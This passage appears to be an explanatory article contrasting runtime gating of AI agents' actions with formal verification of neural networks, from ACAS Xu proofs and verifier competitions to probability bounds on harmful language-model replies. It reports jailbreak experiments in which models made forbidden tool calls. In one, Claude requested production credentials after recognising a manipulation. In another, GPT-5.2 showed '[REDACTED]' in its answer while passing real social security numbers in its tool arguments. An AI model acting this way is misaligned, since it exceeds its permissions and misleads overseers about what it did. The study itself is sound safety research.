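# Runtime action gating versus model-level verification for AI systems

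## What is the difference between verifying a model and gating its actions?

Model-level verification means showing, by proof or by a statistical bound, that a model's outputs have a stated property over a stated set of inputs. Action gating adds a component, called a gate, that sees each action the model proposes before the action takes effect, and allows, blocks or replaces it. A gate can do this without anyone having examined the model. Researchers apply both methods to small neural networks, to language models that operate software, and to machines such as aircraft and cars. The two methods need different evidence, and their guarantees cover different things. The central question is whether a gate alone can be enough to argue that an AI system is safe, with no claim that the model is correct.

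### Terms and a running example

A model here is a trained function that takes in numbers or text and outputs numbers or text. It has no effect on the world by itself. A system is the model together with everything that connects it to the world, such as the software that carries out its requests, the accounts it can use, the sensors that supply its input and the people who supervise it. An action is a step with an effect outside the model, such as a payment, a steering command or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for the surrounding software to run a named function with given arguments. A language model that works through tool calls is usually called an agent.

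Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works through an assistant that acts for one user and has two tools. One sends an e-mail and the other transfers money. Three rules bind it:

- The total transferred to any one recipient in a day never exceeds a fixed cap.
- After the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing further.
- No e-mail containing personal data goes to a recipient outside an approved list.

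These rules make up a policy, which a gate enforces. A policy is defined over sequences of actions because whether one action is allowed can depend on earlier ones. Under a daily cap of 1,000 euros per recipient, for example, a transfer of 400 euros is allowed only if the recipient has received no more than 600 euros that day.

All three rules are also safety properties, in the technical sense that an observer can recognise every violation at some finite point in the sequence of actions. Once a transfer brings the day's total to 1,001 euros, the assistant has broken the cap, and no later action can undo the violation. "The assistant eventually answers every e-mail" is not a safety property, because however long a message has waited, the reply may still come. This distinction largely determines which rules a gate can enforce.

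Checking the cap and the revocation rule requires only a reliable clock and records of amounts, recipients, and whether the user has withdrawn permission. The personal-data rule is harder to check because something has to decide what a piece of text means. Ray leaves that decision to a judge, a fallible model or person. The judge can let a violating e-mail through (a miss) or stop a permitted one (a false block).

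A specification states precisely what a proof or check should establish. For a gate, the specification is the policy. For neural networks, it has a standard form, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes for a yearly contest between verification tools. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool either proves that the property holds, produces an input that violates it, or fails to decide.

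A bad specification undermines both model verification and action gating, even if the proof or the check is flawless. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates verification from validation for this reason. Verification compares a system with its specification and can, in principle, be perfectly accurate. Validation assesses whether meeting the requirements would keep people safe, and it rests on assumptions about the environment that engineers often get wrong.

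The last term, the trusted base, means the parts of a system that must work for its guarantee to hold. For a gate that enforces the daily cap, these include the gate's code, its running totals, the clock, and whatever stops the assistant from reaching the payment service another way. They do not include the language model. For a verified network, they include the verification tool and the match between the network it analysed and the one that runs. Many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, as Ladner and colleagues point out, but real networks compute with rounded numbers. Whether an input very close to the boundary of a property violates that property can therefore depend on the software that runs the network.

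### The two claims

Write $f$ for the model, $X$ for a set of inputs and $Y$ for the set of acceptable outputs. The verification claim is

$\forall x \in X:\ f(x) \in Y$

or in words: for every input in the set, the output has the property. For the assistant, $X$ might contain every situation in which a recipient has already received the full daily cap, and $Y$ every output except a further transfer to that recipient. The claim is about one particular function. If the developer retrains the model, $f$ changes and someone has to redo the proof. The claim also covers nothing outside $X$, and somebody has to write $X$ down. That is easy when a network takes five numbers as input. It is much less obvious how to do it for an assistant that reads free text.

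For the gating claim, let $p$ be any sequence of proposed actions, and let $G(p)$ be the sequence that takes effect after the gate has dealt with each proposal. With $P$ for the policy, the claim is

$\forall p:\ G(p)\ \text{obeys}\ P$

or in words: whatever the model proposes, the executed actions obey the policy. Ray calls a gate with this property sound. The model $f$ appears nowhere in the formula. The proposals could come from a careful model, from one that a malicious e-mail has hijacked, or from a random number generator.

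The daily cap shows how such a claim can be true. The gate keeps a total for each recipient and each day, starting at zero. When the assistant proposes a transfer, the gate checks whether the total plus the new amount is within the cap. If it is, the gate allows the transfer and updates the total. Otherwise, it blocks the transfer. The total never exceeds the cap because it starts below the cap, only allowed transfers change it, and no allowed transfer takes it over. This proof needs no facts about language models, but it does depend on premises about the gate and its surroundings, such as that the gate sees every transfer.

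Soundness alone is also a limited guarantee, because a gate that blocks everything is sound. Ray therefore adds a second requirement, transparency, which means the gate must leave a sequence of proposals unchanged if it already complies with the policy. The scheme in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) guarantees that a stated policy is enforced faithfully, but not that the policy is right. For example, an assistant can pay 900 euros to the wrong supplier and stay within its spending cap. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, lists problems that remain even when the check is sound: facts missing from the gate's model of the world, stale data, bugs in the checker and equipment that fails to carry out the command.

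### Each claim can hold without the other

Suppose someone proves that the assistant's model never outputs a single transfer above 1,000 euros. The model then proposes sending 600 euros to a recipient in the morning and another 600 in the afternoon. Both outputs have the proven property, but together they exceed the cap.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a well-known aviation benchmark. It originally relied on a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks that advise the aircraft to turn left, turn right or carry on. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Some checks failed or ran out of time. But two of the properties required that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, and they found that both held on all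 42 networks tested.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then asked whether aircraft that follow the advice stay apart. They combined the networks with equations of motion and worked backwards from near-collisions, meaning states where the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each command, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. The search usually took less than a minute to find encounters in which the original networks led to a near-collision. In one, the turn command comes as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path and the networks steer it back into it. Such cases are rare. There were about 17 in 1.5 million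 random simulated encounters in which both aircraft stayed at the same altitude.

This does not refute the earlier proofs, which concerned single outputs. Bak and Tran write that "satisfying open-loop properties does not prove the system is safe", where open-loop means concerning one run of the network without its consequences. Katz and colleagues had left collision avoidance for later work. The case also doesn't count against proof itself, since Bak and Tran proved a version of the whole loop safe, with rounded inputs, for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. To do so, they verified the model together with a theory of how aircraft move.

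In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) studied the opposite case, in which a gate holds while the model is wrong. They gave six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. They then sent the models requests for forbidden data, many of them jailbreaks (prompts written to talk a model out of its restrictions). Without special safety wording in the instructions, five of the models attempted a forbidden call in roughly 70 to 80 percent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20 percent. A gate that blocked these calls had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted them, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than about ten percentage points.

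In one run, Claude identified the prompt as a manipulation attempt in its written reasoning and listed good reasons not to cooperate. It then noted that the tools had their own access controls, and requested four production credentials. The gate blocked the requests, which enforced the policy even though the model had failed.

The same experiment shows the limits of such a guarantee. With the gate on, the models' answers exposed planted personal data 6 to 31 percentage points less often, depending on the model, but leaks still occurred. The gate blocked the calls on its list and redacted patterns it recognised, but some of the data evidently got out another way.

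### Trusting the AI, or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a broader version of the same choice. In their "trustworthiness perspective", engineers seek assurance for the AI element itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. This includes model-level verification as well as less rigorous methods. In the "dependability perspective", engineers trust the AI element as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they understand well enough to vouch for.

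Bloomfield and Rushby's case for gating actions starts with how much testing it would take to show that a system is safe. The standard for catastrophic failure in commercial aircraft is about one in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the odds that it will run for as many hours again are only about even. Meeting the standard through testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Aviation needs far less testing because engineers also understand how the system works and why it should have few faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think that kind of understanding is currently out of reach for neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. They therefore base the safety argument mainly on a guard that engineers can understand.

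Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a marked-off block of airspace. Conventional navigation can detect when the aircraft nears the edge, and conventional guidance can take over and turn it back, even if the AI is opaque. A self-driving car is much harder because the guard that checks its actions has to detect pedestrians, which generally takes machine learning. If the guard misperceives the road, it will approve the wrong manoeuvre.

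For that reason they treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, placing each system according to how much its safety argument relies on the AI behaving well. The e-mail assistant falls at more than one point. Its cap resembles the airspace boundary because amounts and dates arrive as plain data, while its personal-data rule resembles the pedestrian problem because the gate needs a judge that can interpret text.

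### What gating is not

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but refusal is a behaviour of the model, so any assurance it gives is a claim about the model and should not be counted as control over actions. Refusal also carries over to tool calls unreliably. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on matched requests, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Part of that gap may come from wording, since only the tool versions named specific tools.

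Cartagena and Teixeira avoid this problem by counting runs in which the model made the forbidden call but refused in its final answer. Even when the instructions stressed safety, they found 219 such runs out of roughly 4,500. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same mismatch between what models say and the calls they make, at a rate of 33.6 percent across seven models with publicly available weights. Newer models may well do better, and safety instructions clearly help. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, such instructions cut one model's rate from 25 percent to 3 percent. But even at a lower rate some forbidden calls still occur, whereas the gating claim covers every sequence of proposals.

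Filtering a model's text differs from both verification and gating. A filter inspects what the user will read, but tool calls go through another channel. In some of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its answer but included the real social security numbers in the arguments of its tool calls. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) distinguishes judging the content of a response from judging the sequence of actions the agent executes. This distinction is less clear when the text is part of the action. Scanning the body of an e-mail for personal data before it is sent is gating, even if the same program filters chat elsewhere.

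Logging comes closest to gating, because a log can apply exactly the same rules. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, sort checks on agents by whether they happen before, during or after execution, and logs serve the last of these. Cartagena and Teixeira ran their rules in one mode that recorded each forbidden call but let it through, and in another that blocked the call. For the assistant, a log would show which transfer broke the cap, but only after the money had gone. That may be enough where someone can reverse the action. Logs also matter when things go wrong in ways no rule anticipated. Bloomfield and Rushby note that logging may itself be a critical function, and point to how hard it was to prove conclusively that the British Post Office's Horizon computer system had failed.

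## What can be proved about a neural network?

In a verification query, a program called a verifier checks whether a network's output meets a condition for every input in a region. For an image classifier, the region might be every image in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than a small amount, and the condition might be that "stop sign" keeps the highest score. The verifier either proves that the condition holds, finds a counterexample (an input in the region whose output breaks the condition), or runs out of time, which leaves the answer "unknown".

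Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. A claim that no counterexample exists usually covers too many inputs to test individually, so accepting it means trusting the verifier's method and code.

### Bounding the output

Most verifiers start by calculating limits on what the network can output anywhere in the region. A very small network is enough to show how. It uses the ReLU function, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero:

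$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$

Let $x_1$ lie between 1 and 2 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and suppose we want to prove that $y$ is at least −0.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, passes a lowest and highest value through each step. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies in [1, 3] and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ in [0, 2]. Neither interval contains a negative number, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lowest value of 1 − 2 = −1 and a highest value of 3 − 0 = 3, so $y$ lies in [−1, 3]. This interval is correct but too wide to prove the property. Reaching −1 would require $x_1 = 1$ in the first term and $x_1 = 2$ in the second, and the interval method does not track that both terms contain the same $x_1$.

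Linear bounds keep that record by carrying formulas in $x_1$ and $x_2$ through the network instead of plain numbers. Since neither ReLU changes anything here, the formula is

$y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$

which lies in [0, 2]. This is the exact range, and the property follows.

### Splitting the harder cases

Verification gets harder when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive. Suppose the range of $x_1$ now starts at 0 instead of 1. The difference $z = x_1 - x_2$ then runs from −1 to 2, and no single linear formula equals ReLU(z) over that range. A verifier can still bound it between straight lines. Over that range, ReLU(z) is at most $\tfrac{2}{3}(z+1)$, the line joining its two end points, and at least $\lambda z$ for any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

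Putting the upper line into the formula for $y$ gives

$y \ge (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{2}{3}(x_1 - x_2 + 1) = \tfrac{1}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{5}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{2}{3} \ge -\tfrac{2}{3}$

This is much better than the −2 that intervals would have given, but it still falls just short of −0.5. The slope of the lower line matters too. The upper bound on $y$ is 3 with $\lambda = 0$ and 2, the exact maximum, with $\lambda = 1$. Verifiers therefore search for good slopes. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, uses gradient ascent, as Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on the 2026 competition.

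To close the remaining gap, the verifier splits the problem into two cases. Where $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second ReLU passes its input through, so $y = 2x_2$. Where $x_1 < x_2$, the second ReLU returns zero, so $y = x_1 + x_2$. In both cases $y$ is at least 0, so the property holds everywhere.

This method is called branch-and-bound. The verifier bounds a region, drops it if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits it and repeats the process on each piece. It can split on neurons, as here, or divide the input region, which works well when there are few inputs. For ReLU networks, the procedure eventually settles every query, at least in exact arithmetic. But each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. The general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every instance.

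### ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have about 300 ReLUs each, while the dedicated tools that preceded *Reluplex* (2017) could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The Reluplex algorithm uses two variables for each ReLU, its input and its output, and at first does not require them to satisfy the ReLU function. It then fixes the violations one by one and splits into cases only when that is not enough. Many ReLUs never needed fixing or splitting, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more.

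The other reason for the success was that people could specify the behavior they wanted. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, from a strong left turn to a strong right turn. An engineer can therefore describe "an intruder directly ahead and closing" as ranges for five physical quantities, and "turn" as a condition on five scores. One property was that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

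The original checks took from seconds to days. In 2026, competition organisers gave verifiers just under two minutes for each of 186 queries on these networks. Three verifiers answered all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The winner needed less than three seconds for most queries.

With so few inputs, a proof can also avoid analysing the layers. Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before it reached the network, so that only finitely many inputs remained, and then ran the network on the relevant ones. Their proof for fast aircraft took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The method works for a network of any size or type, but the grid grows too quickly with the number of inputs to be useful for images.

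Their results also show why testing is a poor substitute for proof. In 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, they found no near-collision in which the protected aircraft flew faster than about 452 feet per second, but their systematic search found one at 882 feet per second.

### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation has to follow every layer of the network. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and accepts a small chance of being wrong. Take a classifier $f$ and an image $x$, make many copies of the image, and add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns whichever class $f$ gives most often on such copies. If $f$ gives class A with probability at least $p_A$, and $p_A$ is above one half, then $g$ returns A for every image closer to $x$ than

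$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and distance is ordinary Euclidean distance over all pixel values.

When the image moves, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The formula comes from the worst case for a given $p_A$, which is the classifier where A loses its majority soonest. That classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement, exactly $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original image. The probability of A drops to one half when the centre of the cloud reaches this boundary.

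For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the radius is about 0.58 when $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, changing every value by 2/255 moves the image a distance of 0.43, so the guarantee covers that change.

The chance of error comes from having to estimate $p_A$ from samples. If the network classifies all of 10,000 noisy copies as A, then $p_A$ is at least 0.9993 with 99.9 percent confidence, and the radius is about 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies would only raise the radius to 3.8σ. Adding more noise increases σ but also makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee applies to $g$, not $f$, so a system that relies on it has to run the network many times for each decision.

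Some verifiers offer other statistical guarantees. Ladner and colleagues list two, NNV and n2v, that can use conformal prediction. This method calibrates its error rate on sample data and handles larger networks than NNV's exact methods can.

### The 2026 competition

The yearly competition VNN-COMP gives the best picture of what verifiers can do. Entrants get networks and properties in standard formats and run on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an answer of "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers group related queries into benchmarks and scale the scores on each so that the best tool gets 100. On one benchmark, the verifier NeuralSAT answered 963 queries correctly but scored zero because it answered 86 wrongly.

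Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The main track consisted of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Bak and others built Vibecheck, a new entrant, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track.

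The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won that year too. In both years, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors.

In 2026 the winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The results vary a lot between kinds of network:

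| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Not settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

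The sentence classifiers supply almost a third of all the queries, and without them the winner's share falls to 91 percent. Size is a bad guide to difficulty, since the largest network in the table caused no trouble and the small transformers caused a great deal. This is partly because the queries cover different ranges of inputs. Some of the VGG-16 queries let only a single pixel vary, while the transformer queries let every pixel vary. The people who set the transformer queries had also removed the images that a basic method could already handle. The 94 percent is therefore a share of a selected set of queries and doesn't show what share of useful properties a verifier can settle.

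Branch-and-bound probably accounts for much of the winner's lead. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but produced only 544 proofs.

How much can be proved about a network also depends on how developers train it. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One of these classified 85 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 60 percent both correct and stable when each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may shift by up to 2. A narrower network classified slightly fewer photographs correctly, 84 percent, but 66 percent could be proved. For shifts of up to 8, another network of the same narrower design classified 57 percent correctly, and 35 percent could be proved. The proofs were allowed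 up to 1,000 seconds of computing per image.

### Wrong answers and rounding

The organisers counted 1,135 wrong answers in the main track. Of these, 955 came from one unfinished tool, Agate, whose developer reports a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, so they are weak evidence about proof methods. NeuralSAT gave 94 and the winner gave one.

A false proof is the more worrying kind of error, and the competition can miss it. When tools disagree, the organisers run the claimed counterexample to see whether it breaks the property. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, a false proof is not penalised. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the winner reported 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the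 benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

Not every result marked "proved" is a proof. SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Its developer describes such answers as unsound, but the tool still got full marks on two benchmarks.

Two benchmarks directly test verifiers for wrong answers. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and the other, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where standard searches are unlikely to find them. The winner's single wrong answer came on SoundnessBench. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require verifiers to supply proofs of their "no counterexample" answers, which would reduce the need to trust the verifier.

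Rounding can also make a counterexample break a property on one machine and not on another, as the organisers found in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by no more than a millionth. The looser scoring accepted more counterexamples, any of which could contradict a tool's reported proof. SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, and NNV's from none to 19.

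The 2026 rules are a compromise. A counterexample must now lie exactly inside the input region, and the organisers run it on fixed software. If the network's output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise another tool's proof. This makes the scoring repeatable, but it does not establish how the network behaves on other hardware.

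A more direct approach is to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test cases for this, written as complete C programs with known answers. They range from single activation functions to whole networks.

### What a proof leaves out

Even a flawless proof covers only the region specified in the query. For image classifiers, that region is usually a tiny neighbourhood around one test photograph, and new photographs will lie outside it. Someone could run the verifier again on each new image, but without a correct label it could prove only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is right. Regions with a physical meaning can be very small too. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves, and the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a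 millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

The bigger obstacle is writing the property down at all.

ACAS Xu avoided this because its inputs were already distances and angles. A pedestrian detector receives pixels. A formula that picked out the images containing a pedestrian could itself serve as the detector, but no one has such a formula.

Researchers usually work around this by asking a narrower question, whether the network's output stays stable near a labelled example. In the competition's object-detection benchmark, the property holds if at least one predicted box still marks the same object with enough confidence after a small change to the image. This is much weaker than a guarantee that a car sees every pedestrian.

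Another approach uses a second network to define the images. In one benchmark, a generator draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier then checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance correctly from the image. The input region has a clear meaning and only five inputs, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. It excludes glare or an unusual vehicle if the generator never draws them.

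Better specification languages can express more properties, but someone still has to define what a pedestrian is. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that verifiers share a formal language for properties, VNN-LIB, while methods that train networks to satisfy properties have no shared language. The first version of VNN-LIB could not compare two runs of the same network. The 2026 version can, so it can express monotonicity, for example that raising an input never lowers an output. On 50 new monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu, four verifiers found a counterexample every time.

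Finally, the proof covers only the network's output. The ACAS Xu near-collisions arose from how the advisories and the aircraft's movement combined over time. In one that Bak and Tran traced, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump was the cause.

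For small control systems, researchers can include part of the system's environment in the query. One competition benchmark builds the equations of motion into the network and covers the whole bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12 of its queries. Another benchmark does the same for a simplified drone, using a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion. A proof there applies to the small network's version of the motion, so someone still has to show that the real drone moves the same way.

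## What can be certified about a large language model?

The methods that settle queries about ACAS Xu fail on large language models, most obviously because of the models' size. A language model is a transformer network that predicts one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Even the winner of the 2026 verification competition left many queries unresolved on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, while the language models discussed below have between 3 billion and 70 billion. Developers of the strongest models also keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot run a verifier that needs them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives both problems as reasons to treat the model as a black box.

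Describing the inputs is harder too. Text has no equivalent of the small range of pixel values around a photograph, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, and a paraphrase can change every word but keep the meaning. Checking every prompt is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives more than $10^{51}$ prompts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try a number of prompts proportional to the total.

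A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. One prompt can therefore lead to a huge number of different replies, so it is natural to bound the probability of a bad one.

Harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so researchers substitute a program, called an oracle, that accepts or rejects a reply. Every certificate below is relative to some oracle. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) verifies the smaller classifiers that screen a model's text, so its result applies to those classifiers rather than the model.

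### Bounding the probability of a bad reply

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bound the probability that a model's reply to one given prompt satisfies one given oracle. The probability of a complete reply $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. With $\mu(s)$ for that product, the quantity is

$P = \sum_{s\ \text{accepted}} \mu(s)$

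where the sum runs over every complete reply that the oracle accepts. There are far too many replies to add up, but some are much likelier than others, so the BEAVER algorithm explores the likeliest beginnings first. The probability of the replies it has found acceptable is a lower bound on $P$. One minus the probability of the replies it has found unacceptable is an upper bound. Both hold whenever the search stops, with no sampling error.

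In a worked example, a user asks a made-up model for a command that lists all files, and the oracle rejects any reply containing `rm`, `chmod` or the path of the password file. The first run of the model gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15 and `rm` 0.12. The search follows `ls` and finds the complete replies `ls -la` and `ls`, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.18. The oracle accepts both, which raises the lower bound to 0.48. A harmless `echo` command raises it by another 0.10. The oracle then rejects `rm -rf /home`, which has a probability of 0.09, and the upper bound falls to 0.91. After eight runs of the model, every unexplored beginning has a probability below the chosen tolerance of 0.08, so the search stops with $P$ between 0.58 and 0.91. Rejecting every beginning that starts with `rm` or `chmod` as soon as it appeared would have lowered the upper bound to 0.83, since nothing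 later in the reply can make it acceptable.

Wadhwa and colleagues ran the method on five open-weight models, with 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt paired a request with jailbreak instructions. In one task, the request was for a person's e-mail address, and the oracle rejected replies containing any of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron e-mail archive. In another, the request was to continue C or C++ code from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. In the third, it was to finish a sentence chosen to provoke toxic language. A prompt is "risky" if the bounds prove that the probability of a bad reply is above 10 percent, "safe" if they prove that it is not, and "open" otherwise.

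| Model | Leaked addresses (risky / safe / open) | Insecure code (risky / safe / open) | Toxic text (risky / safe / open) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
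| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The method is good at proving that prompts are risky. On toxic text, it certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier based on random sampling, with less than a quarter of the model runs. Each code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues drew the prompts at random from a larger collection, so they could also conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the address prompts in that collection are risky for each model.

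The search is much weaker at proving safety. A prompt labeled "safe" may still produce a bad reply one time in ten, so the label is generous. To prove that the chance of a bad reply is below one in a million, the search would have to resolve almost all of the probability, and it is far from doing that. On the code prompts with Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 28 times as many model runs, but the unresolved probability fell only from 39 to 15 percent on average.

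Long replies are another obstacle. The experiments capped replies at 16 tokens for addresses and 32 for the other tasks, but an agent may write thousands. For two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning, held it fixed and bounded only the short answer that followed. The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

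In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same tree of replies but steer the search towards harmful ones. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless example replies, then give priority to beginnings that resemble the harmful ones. The result is valid even if this comparison is unreliable. Each harmful reply found has a known probability, and the sum of these probabilities is a lower bound on the true probability of harm for that prompt. The method assumes that a harmful reply stays harmful whatever text follows it.

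In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked how to make an explosive for a bomb, and an oracle checked its replies for the names of three chemicals. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful reply, which gave an interval of 0 to 5.2 percent for the probability of one. The directed search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. For Phi-4 and a milder prompt, the search proved a lower bound of only about 2 in 100 trillion, thirteen orders of magnitude below the upper limit of 26 percent from sampling. A lower bound can show that harm is possible, but it cannot show that harm is rare. The oracle is also crude, since it would reject a reply that named one of the chemicals in a warning.

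### Certifying a population of prompts

Lumos, a programming language that Chaudhary and colleagues designed, lets the prompt vary. A tester describes a population of prompts as a graph of linked elements, with rules for random sampling. The software draws prompts independently, counts the acceptable responses and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, to bound the probability that the system responds acceptably to a prompt from that population. This works on closed models because it needs only their responses. The result depends on the draws being independent and the responses being marked correctly.

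Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models that take both images and text, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated driving scenes, using 200 scenes per test. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL answered correctly with a probability between 0.78 and 0.88 in clear weather, at 95 percent confidence. In hard rain, the interval was 0.03 to 0.10. These errors were overcautious, since the model refused a turn that was possible, though Chaudhary and colleagues call the result a critical safety risk. The braking results are more worrying. In clear weather, Llava judged correctly whether the car had to stop with a probability between 0.19 and 0.30, which is worse than chance. In one scene, it described the road as clear despite a barrier ahead.

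They also combined Lumos with BEAVER to test whether models leak e-mail addresses under adversarial prompts. With one reply per prompt at default settings, the interval for the probability that Qwen-3 4B keeps an address private was 0.94 to 0.99. When they used BEAVER to cover the full range of possible replies, the bounds averaged 0.52 to 0.76. The results are compatible because they concern different ways of choosing tokens, but someone who read only the first would be far too confident that the model keeps addresses private.

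### Replacing the model with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the model with a weighted automaton, which is easier to check. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Each move between states has a weight, and the weights determine the value the automaton assigns to the string, such as a probability. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing weighted automata and checking their properties.

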